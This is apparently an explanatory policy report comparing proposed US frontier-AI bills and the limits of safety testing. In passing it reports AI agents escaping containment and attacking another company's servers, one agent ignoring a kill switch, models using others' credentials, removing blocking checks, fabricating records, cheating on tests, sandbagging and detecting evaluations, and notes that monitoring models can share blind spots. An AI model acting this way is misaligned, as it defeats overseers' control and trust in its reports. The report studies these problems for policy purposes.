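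To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Helping someone build a nuclear weapon would apparently not qualify unless one of those causes was also involved. The FRONTIER Act's definition, by contrast, covers nuclear, chemical and radiological weapons.

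Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, pointed to further hurdles in the text. The head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to that explanation. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer and others, but Calvin found no matching instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. The department would have to convince the judge from the beginning, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a judge would review a final stop order only for unreasonableness.

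Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives an amateur accurate instructions for making a dangerous virus. The department asks for an order. The company's lawyers reply that the risk is not imminent because nobody is known to be planning an attack. They propose a filter that blocks questions about viruses instead. The department's experts think people could get around the filter in an afternoon, but they can't be sure until someone does. The company also shows the judge how much money the order would cost it. The department might still win, especially if its tests were good, but a judge who was unsure would have to leave the model on sale.

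Bullock offered the best defense of this arrangement. He thought the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic for proposing it, though he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Its main weaknesses were that it allowed almost no rulemaking and gave the government limited power to shut models down, but he noted that these are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about such abuse. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reported. A court requirement would protect Anthropic from arbitrary orders, but would equally protect a company with a dangerous model.

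### State laws and state courts

The draft would override state and local rules on public disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports, which are the core of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Calvin objected even more strongly to a clause that seemed intended to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model, even to protect their residents from an imminent catastrophe. Only the federal government could then suspend a model.

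Eight states suing OpenAI had asked a court to bar further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards were in place, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If Calvin read the clause correctly, the draft might rule out such an order, depending on whether it applied to pending lawsuits.

Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". In its framework that month, the company opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures the framework proposed. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York assembly, said Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, including on internal use and reporting deadlines. He argued that by the company's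 own test, the bill should not have overridden any state law.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on October 18, conceding that the wording on state laws was not precise enough. He said the company would rewrite it, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). The new wording would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. In the reply that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Cimino does not say whether state courts could order a shutdown, which was Calvin's main complaint.

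He was less definite about the rest. He compared the draft's power to block models to workplace safety law, which lets officials ask a judge to stop an imminent danger. He agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used" but did not propose a lower one. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are the wrong comparison because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He said officials should be able to halt a model first and argue in court afterward. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so the amount of evidence the department would have to bring is probably a bigger obstacle than the need to go to court.

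Cimino also said the draft left the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. That is hard to reconcile with a clause that forbids any other department, agency or officer to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The two are consistent only if the clause is narrower than it sounds, for instance if it applies only to orders based on the bill's own list of risks.

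The critics were too harsh on some points. Mowshowitz complained that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything in the draft, because it caused far less than $1 billion in damage. He is probably right about blocking a model, but Cimino said the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems, which is what OpenAI's agents did. The draft would also let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model, a provision Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

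Other critics thought the draft went too far. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said its threshold for frontier systems was so low that the bill could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики*. Cimino promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and to propose requirements for evaluators, including ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient ones. Anthropic had not released a final version by October 22, and no revised text was public by early December.

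### Who must prove what

| | Senate proposal, as reported in September | Anthropic's draft, as published in October |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | That it is taking reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe | What its tests found and how it manages risks |
| To whom | The Secretary of Commerce, on request | The public, and an evaluator that it may pay |
| What the government must show to block a model | That the model is unsafe; the test was unsettled | An imminent risk of catastrophe from a listed cause, with no adequate alternative |
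| To whom | Unsettled; the company could go to federal court | A federal judge in Washington, D.C. |

The Senate proposal would require more of developers than Anthropic's draft. A company that had kept poor records could be unable to prove reasonable care, even if its model was harmless. Under Anthropic's draft, the same company might get a critical report from its evaluator, but the department would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent before it could stop the model.

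How much this difference matters depends on what the Secretary could do about an unconvincing answer. If the Secretary could block a release just because the developer's proof of care was weak, the duty would work much like an approval requirement for any developer the Secretary chose to question. If the Secretary also had to prove that the model was dangerous, a developer could give a poor answer and release the model anyway. The negotiators had not publicly settled this when the talks stalled.

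## Proposals on AI that builds AI, certification and shutdown

Other members of Congress have proposed regulating a single ability, such as designing new AI, or requiring a single safeguard, such as an off switch. Some of these proposals are bills, and others are still plans.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna | Announced in September |
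| "Skinny bill" against self-improvement | Casar | Announced in November, as an idea |
| Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | Warner | Introduced in July |
| SAFE AI Act on abusive images | Warner | Text released in July |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Schatz and Kim | Introduced in October |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Introduced in July |
| SAFE AI Act on frontier models | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Outline released in November |

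### A ban on self-improvement

Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in a September 12 essay that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, was already happening rapidly and might outpace people's ability to control it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley Democrat, replied that Amodei had not gone nearly far enough and called for a ban.

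Khanna's planned bill would prohibit such self-improving models, as well as any model that rewrites its own main goals or the controls that keep it contained and let people turn it off. The ban would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. Khanna has also co-sponsored S. 5493, the Sanders–Casar bill. As of November 18, he was still only planning to introduce his own bill, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

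A ban on AI self-improvement is the most direct attempt to hold back further progress, because it would restrict the process that produces the next model. It would apply whatever the size of the training run, so it would cover advances from better methods that a pause based on computing power can miss. It would also give other safeguards more time to work. If AI doubled the speed of research, a yearly audit would have to cover as much progress as two years used to bring. But human researchers could continue without AI, so the ban alone would slow progress rather than end it.

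### Where the line would fall

IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reported that Khanna says he wants to ban "AI that can train itself" without people's involvement, and that nobody can build it yet. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had warned that AI was already improving itself. Both can be right, because AI can take over research gradually. A model might finish a line of code for a researcher, run an experiment she designed, or choose the experiments itself, and eventually it might train its successor without human approval.

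Khanna's description fits only that last stage. A company might comply by having an employee approve every training run, even if he approved 200 a day without reviewing them. The ban in S. 5493 on systems that "greatly accelerate" research would apply much earlier, possibly to what the leading companies do now.

Congress could try to base the threshold on a number, such as the share of research that AI does. Anthropic put this share at 26% in August, counting work where people supervised only the general direction. But each company would measure its own share, and it could classify a task as human-led because a person had typed the request.

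Another candidate is the speed of progress. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025. It published the estimate on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. If so, without that help the models would have been improving less than one and a half times as fast as before.

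The estimate covers one company and only tasks with clear goals. It leaves out decisions such as which research idea deserves a year's work, so a doubling on METR's measure doesn't mean that research as a whole went twice as fast. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Still, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is a good reason not to leave the measuring to companies.

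Speed would be an awkward legal limit because measuring it takes months of data, so a company would learn only afterwards that it had broken the law. Anthropic's safety policy avoids this problem with a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A company can apply such a threshold to itself, but it would be hard to enforce as law because a prosecutor would struggle to prove what executives expected.

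Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its estimate. He later told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on self-improvement might even win Republican support, Reason reported. A bill without the new department and the wider pause in S. 5493 would probably appeal more to Republicans, but with no agency to rule on borderline cases, judges would have to do so in criminal trials.

Vague definitions do less harm in a reporting rule, since a company that reports a harmless case loses little. Cantwell's framework would have developers report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", according to Crowell & Moring, and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a text dated June 23 from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, lists evidence that a model can "materially accelerate or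 automate" research "when unprompted". But a model that did a month of research because an employee asked would apparently fall outside that description.

Some skeptics would wait to set standards. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* concedes that the public now relies mostly on faith in the companies, and that no testing is required for AI systems engineered by other AI systems. It still opposes setting standards for now, on the grounds that policymakers probably could not design them. This objection applies more strongly to a permanent technical standard than to a reporting rule, which would give policymakers some of the knowledge they lack.

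### Khanna's licenses

Khanna's bill would also create a federal agency to write safety rules and license both the training and the deployment of frontier models, Stan reported. The agency could keep models off the market if they failed its tests. But its future officials would decide how much a developer had to prove.

Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. They would have been more likely than an outside regulator to notice the forbidden internet access at OpenAI in May. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. The ban on disabling these protections would need an exception for tests that developers deliberately run without safeguards, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

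AI companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. An insurer could block a release that the agency had licensed by refusing to cover it. The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the full cost of a possible accident. Congress responded by limiting the industry's liability.

### Warner's testing bills

Warner's main testing bill is the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5061. His office says the bill would set up "a mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models before deployment (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026)). A developer would have to enter each frontier model in a public registry. At least 21 days before release, it would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to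 the model's weights and the software needed to run it, according to PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from a service that tracks legislation.

Developers would therefore have to submit the model, but PRIA's summary mentions no passing grade and no power to refuse release. If the NSA found on day 20 that a model was very good at hacking power stations, the developer could apparently still release it on day 22. The fixed period would protect developers from delays by the agency, unlike the open-ended testing in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

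A developer that skipped the process would get seven days' notice to withdraw the model and fix the violation. If it didn't, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, a tenth of the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The notice period works for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but a developer that had published the weights could take them down within the week and owe nothing, while thousands of people kept their copies.

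Even so, S. 5061 would be a real change from current policy. President Trump's June executive order lets developers choose whether to submit models up to 30 days before release, and the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

The Warner bill that Cruz blocked in September could have gone further, because its AI Safety Board could have set a binding standard that barred the release of a model that failed a test. In October Warner introduced the AI Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Schatz wants Congress to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens, according to Grube's *Schatz Pushes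 AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026).

Warner's SAFE AI Act is much narrower than its short name suggests. The full name is Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence, and the bill concerns sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing and verifying models, and federal agencies could not buy a system capable of generating such images. A company whose system failed could therefore lose its federal customers, but Warner's office describes no ban on selling the system to anyone else.

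### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, concerns whether an AI system's operator can turn it off. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down.

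A company would have to keep this ability but would not have to prove it before release. The bill requires the department to verify a shutdown only after ordering one. Officials could investigate earlier, and their rules might include shutdown drills, but the bill doesn't require drills. A drill would be worth having because a kill switch can fail. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and ran until someone intervened manually.

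The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at current cloud prices. The company must also sell access to such technology and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A laboratory that kept all its powerful models to itself would be exempt. As computing gets cheaper, developers will be able to use more of it before reaching the $100 million threshold, but the department would have to revisit the definitions every year and could tighten them.

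The department could order a shutdown or a milder step after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system interfering with a shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitoring mechanism, pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or unintentionally killing at least 10 people or causing $100 million in damage. Only the last involves harm, so officials could act before anyone was hurt, but not on a prediction that an incident would occur. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the power more loosely, as applying to any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

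Because of this difference, Lieu's bill might not have covered his own best example. On June 12 the Commerce Department used an export control directive to get Anthropic's two most powerful models taken offline, having concluded that their safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu argues that the government had to improvise with a trade rule because it had no procedure for AI emergencies. The government did improvise, but it was acting on a risk, and his bill would have authorized the order only if a covered incident had already occurred. Otherwise, officials would still have needed the trade rule.

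The Hugging Face attack might not have counted either, because the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. The government could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test. That is the better reading, but the bill should say so. The gap may be there because the version Lieu's office posted is dated July 13, before the public knew of the attack.

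Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum for defying a stop order under the FRONTIER Act. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court without waiting for a final order, which the FRONTIER Act would not usually allow.

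Like a stop order, a shutdown order would not affect stolen or published copies of a model and would help only if somebody knew which system to shut down.

### The Jacobs–Maloy–Beyer outline

Jacobs and Maloy, the sponsors of the ATOMIC Act, released an outline of the second SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) on November 19 with Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Outsiders would check the companies' work, and the government would have emergency authority to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger".

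Maloy said companies should "be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That puts a duty on developers before release, but a company could meet it without showing that its system is safe. The emergency power resembles the FRONTIER Act's stop orders, and the announcement describes no general requirement for federal approval.

Unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the sponsors' proposal would let states pass laws stricter than the federal rules. Trahan released her own plan for a federal minimum the same day. Obernolte had not accepted her plan, so Maloy's support gave the idea a Republican sponsor in the House. Beyer said the three were still taking advice on the text and working with the committees that would handle it.

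## One model under each bill: the demands compared

A hypothetical company has taken in $20 billion over the past three years and spent $15 billion on AI. It has just trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the model can do much of the work of AI research. It tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons, but the results were inconclusive. The company now wants to train the model further, let its own researchers use it, and then sell access to the public.

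Today the company could do all three without federal approval. This comparison of the main proposals assumes that each has been law long enough for its offices to be working, except where a pause comes first.

### What the company could do

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, the company could still do all three. It would have to join the Energy Department's testing program and hand over whatever the department needed for it, possibly including the weights. The testers would examine weapons risks, because the bill lists weaponization by adversaries among its incidents of concern, according to Congress Docket. They would probably also study the model's research ability, since the department's plan for Congress must cover "automated AI development capabilities". But the company would decide whether to release the model, whatever the testers found. The U.S. Congress text of the bill does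 not specify who would decide whether the company had cooperated, or who would impose the fine if it hadn't.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493, the company would have to pause development because its model is 30 times over the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one that was not already released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would last until the new department had written its safety rules and was fully staffed. If "fully staffed" is meant literally, a few vacancies could prolong the pause.

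Ending the pause would not help this company much. A model that can do much of the work of AI research probably has the first precursor characteristic, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate that research. If so, the company could not lawfully use the model internally or even keep it. It might have to remove the ability under the department's supervision before applying for approval.

The weapons tests would matter more if the model were poor at research. In the release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, Casar said the bill would also halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons. Inconclusive tests would not be enough to convict anyone, because prosecutors would have to prove that the model had that capacity. But such tests probably wouldn't be enough to get the department's approval either, and the company would need that approval to sell the model.

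The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the company do all three, but with much more paperwork. Its revenue and spending put it in the top level of developers, so it would have to meet every requirement in the bill, including publishing a safety framework and giving an IVO, the licensed outside assessor, access to its unredacted records. The model's research ability would matter only if it made one of the dangers in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk more likely, because automated research is not itself one of those dangers.

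An unfavorable report from the assessor wouldn't block the release, but the company's own framework might. If the company had promised there to hold back any model until tests ruled out that it could help with weapons, selling this one would break the law. The company could go ahead if it had promised only to hold back models that tests had shown to be dangerous. Unless the federal minimum requirements set the burden of proof, the company would choose its own.

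The Secretary of Commerce could also issue a provisional stop order. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If the Secretary made clearer test results one of those conditions, the order would become a short-lived approval requirement. But if the tests were still inconclusive after 45 days, the order would probably lapse, because the Secretary could hardly make the finding that a final order requires.

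The unpublished Senate draft is the hardest to apply. The company could probably keep training the model and using it internally, since Reuters reported only a power to block a release. If the Secretary of Commerce asked for proof of reasonable steps, good records might be enough despite the inconclusive tests. But the Secretary could reply that a careful company would have run more tests before selling the model, and the senators had not settled which view would prevail.

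| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence required | Judge | Burden of proof | Result if the evidence is inconclusive | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | More than 10^26 operations | Materials the Energy Department needs for its tests | The department reports risks; nobody rules on safety | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | The company may release the model | At least $1 million a day; the text names no enforcer |
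| S. 5493 (Sanders–Casar), from the sponsors' summaries and press accounts | At least 10^25 operations, or a precursor characteristic | Evidence that satisfies the new department; the summaries set no standard | The Department of Artificial Intelligence; a court in criminal cases | The company, to win approval; prosecutors, to convict | Probably no approval and no release | Up to 20 years in prison; a 10-year ban from the industry; dissolution of the company |
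| H.R. 9925 (FRONTIER Act) | More than 10^26 operations; further duties depend on revenue and spending | A safety framework, audits, a report at release and assessors' reports | An assessor on precautions; the Secretary of Commerce on stop orders | The Secretary, to justify a stop order | The company may release the model unless its own framework forbids it; a provisional order could interrupt sales for up to 45 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million a day for defying a stop order, and prison if willful |
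| Senate draft, from press accounts | The most capable models; no published threshold | Proof of reasonable steps, on request | The Secretary of Commerce, with a role for federal courts | The company, on its precautions; unsettled for blocking a model | Unsettled | None reported |

The company's revenue averages about $18 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would take about 5% of it. That is the minimum fine under S. 2938 and the maximum for a single violation of the FRONTIER Act's ordinary duties. Defying a stop order could cost the company more than half its revenue. State attorneys general who opt in could also enforce the FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines, so the company could be fined even if a friendly administration in Washington ignored its violations.

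### A small company with the same model

A company doesn't have to be huge to train such a model. If each chip performs a thousand trillion operations per second, the training run takes about 83 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $170 million. So suppose the company has taken in only $30 million over three years and spent $300 million on AI.

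Its duties under S. 2938 and S. 5493 would not change, because both bills base coverage on the model, not on the company's finances. But the fines would hurt the company far more. It takes in about $27,000 a day, and the minimum fine under S. 2938 would be more than 36 times that amount.

The FRONTIER Act would demand much less of the small company. The company would be in the lowest level, where its main duty before release would be to publish a report on the model. If it had no safety framework, it could apparently leave the inconclusive weapons tests out of that report. The Secretary could still issue a stop order, but might not learn of any reason to issue one.

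One of the bill's sponsors defended this approach in the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, saying that it "allows smaller innovators to spend their time building new technologies". That is a good reason to spare companies that train small models, but the threshold of 10^26 operations already does so. The small company's model here is just as dangerous as the large company's, and probably has fewer people watching over it.

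The accounts of the Senate draft do not mention a minimum size. If the duty of care did cover the small company, a lack of money probably would not excuse it, because courts generally hold small businesses to the same standard of reasonable care as large ones.

### Publishing the weights

If the original large company wanted to publish the model's weights so that anyone could download and run the model, S. 2938 would impose the same conditions as it would for selling access.

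Under S. 5493, the company still could not release the model. If it had published the weights before the bill became law, the pause would forbid people who had downloaded them from fine-tuning the model, even for something harmless such as translating medical records. Because this model can do AI research, the ban on possessing precursor systems might also make their copies illegal.

The FRONTIER Act would let the company publish the weights unless a stop order or its own framework prevented it. An assessor who knew of the plan would have good reason to call the company's precautions inadequate, because filters on the company's servers don't work on copies running elsewhere. But assessors have to report only every six months, and the company could publish its report on the model on the same day as the weights, so officials might not learn of the release until it was too late to reverse.

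A duty of care could make a bigger difference here, because Learned Hand's formula weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Another month of testing costs about the same whether the company sells access or publishes the weights. But it is likely to prevent more harm if the company publishes the weights, because it can't withdraw the model if a danger appears later. A court might therefore find it reasonable to sell access after inconclusive tests but unreasonable to publish the weights. The Senate draft might have led to that result, though none of the press accounts mention open models.

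### A clear failure

Finally, suppose the tests show conclusively that the model gives amateurs accurate instructions for making a dangerous virus despite its safeguards.

The company could still release the model under S. 2938. Blumenthal complained that AI companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. His bill would make it harder for a company to release an unsafe product without knowing it was unsafe, but would not make the release illegal. The Energy Department's report might still deter the company, because victims' lawyers could use it as evidence of negligence. They might have difficulty obtaining it, though, since the testing would be classified.

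S. 5493 already forbids the model because of its research ability, so the failure would mainly strengthen a prosecution. Executives who had read the results and kept the model would find it hard to deny that they knew of the risk.

The change would be greatest under the FRONTIER Act. An assessor that judged the risk imminent would have to alert the Secretary, who would have solid evidence for a stop order. The order could cover further training and internal use as well as release. The company could best argue that a model nobody outside can use does not present an "imminent" risk, but that argument would weaken once it had set a release date. If the company then built a working safeguard, the Secretary would have to lift the order. If the Secretary did nothing, only the company's own framework could keep the model off the market.

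Under the Senate draft, a company that released the model without fixing the problem would almost certainly breach its duty of care. The Secretary would also have good grounds for blocking the release, whether the final text let the department act alone or required it to go to a judge first.

### Which demands have support from both parties

Of the four proposals, only S. 5493 would clearly require the company to convince the government that its model is safe before selling it. S. 2938 would require the company to cooperate with tests. The FRONTIER Act would mostly require precautions and disclosure, and the Senate draft would have required reasonable care.

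Both parties have backed the weaker demands. The bill from Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, contains a program that also appears in the proposal from Sen. Blackburn's office. U.S. Congress lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act. In the Senate talks, two Republican leaders negotiated with Klobuchar, a Democrat. The kill switch bill and the outline from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer also have sponsors from both parties, and neither would require general approval before release.

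The best-known backers of S. 5493 in Congress are Sanders, an independent, and the Democrats Casar, Khanna and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona. Khanna's own licensing plan has no announced Republican sponsor. Casar also disagrees with the FRONTIER Act's sponsors about who should judge a model. He opposes relying solely on auditors that the companies pay and wants a federal agency like the one for nuclear weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

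But Republicans have supported stronger demands before. Hawley's 2023 framework included licensing, as did the 2024 letter that Romney and Jerry Moran signed. Even after Romney's group dropped the license, its bill would have let officials prohibit a release. Inconclusive weapons tests might have been enough to stop this company's model if officials chose to review it. Neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act would give officials that much power over a release.

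## What safety tests can and cannot show

Much of the comparison above depended on inconclusive weapons tests. Inconclusive results are common because tests are poor at showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and this is getting harder to show as models improve.

### Kinds of evidence

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. The simplest are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Others give the model a realistic job, such as breaking into a simulated company network. To find the limit of a dangerous ability, testers usually switch off the model's safeguards and give it tools and plenty of time.

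In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or automated systems try to make a model misbehave. They can change their approach when the model refuses, which a fixed benchmark doesn't allow. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, says the results depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make. Two competent red teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

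Tests of behavior examine what a model does when it has a choice. A tester might give an agent a job, show it a warning that forbids the easiest way to finish, and record whether it stops. Developers also watch how their models behave during training and in ordinary use, and some use AI agents as auditors to look for failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes all three methods. The company's auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

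In a safety case, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, a developer argues from evidence that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model that knows a lot about viruses. Its safety case might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that a filter catches most of what gets past the refusals, and that staff will notice and ban anyone who keeps trying. Test results would support each claim, and a reviewer could challenge any claim. The case would cover only selling access. If the developer published the weights, the filter and the staff would no longer protect anyone, and the developer would need a new argument.

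### Presence and absence

Applicants for approval under the Sanders–Casar bill would prove little by showing that their model failed at a dangerous task. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low, especially when the red team had limited access or resources.

A model may also deliberately score below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that a model might do this on tests of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. The company also notes that people could instruct a model to sandbag. That possibility matters for an approval requirement because the applicant trains the model and makes money only if it passes.

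A high score can also mislead, because a model may have cheated to get it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that five of them broke the rules in cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Each model did so in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs, for example by searching the internet for the answer. AISI thought the true rates could be higher because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

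A model that looks up an answer during a test gets credit for a skill it may not have, so its score is a poor measure of ability. The test is still useful evidence of how the model behaves, since nobody told it to cheat. Testers have to read what the model did as well as the score, which takes far longer than checking the score alone.

### How many trials a small risk requires

If a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of its uses, the probability that testers see no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

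The testers want the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with their results. By the usual 95% standard, this is the rate *p* at which *n* tests would all pass only 5% of the time, so they solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

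This is unaffordable for long tasks. One of AISI's cybersecurity tests, described below, cost a median of $168 per run with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and took the model 15.4 hours. Three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. At that rate, a model that answers 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day, which is tolerable if the failures are rude replies but not if they are instructions for making a virus. Today's measured rates for some kinds of misbehavior are much higher. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security start-up Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to test how often agents cheat on their tasks. The best model cheated 0.8% of the time, and two of Anthropic's models cheated 4.1% of the time. An agent that faced ten such situations a day would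 cheat about once every 12 days at the lower rate and once every two or three days at the higher one.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose testers run 25 scenarios 40 times each and see no failures. If the 1,000 runs are independent, the failure rate is below 0.3%. But if a model that passes a scenario once will always pass it, the repeats add no information, so the testers have only 25 trials and the failure rate could be as high as 12%.

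Some users search for requests that make a model fail and post them online. A request that a random test would hit once in ten million tries can then make the model fail for everyone who copies it. Copies of a model also share its flaws and can influence one another, as OpenAI's agents did in July on their message board. A thousand copies might therefore make the same unusual mistake on the same morning, which a thousand employees are unlikely to do.

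Aircraft makers have the same problem. Regulators generally expect any one kind of catastrophic system failure on an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by test flights alone would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, so engineers test the parts and calculate how often they would fail together. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

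AI developers can't yet do this calculation with any confidence. They do add layers of protection, which Bengio and colleagues recommend because one safeguard can catch what another misses. But multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. Developers typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and a trick that fools one agent may well fool the other.

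### Models that recognize a test

Testers also assume that a model will behave in use as it did in testing. On December 2, 2026, AISI published evidence that this assumption is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models and finds that many of the properties that let people oversee a model are eroding, some faster than expected.

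In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. Neither result proves that the model changed its behavior, but when a model suspects it is being tested, evaluators cannot be sure that it is behaving as usual.

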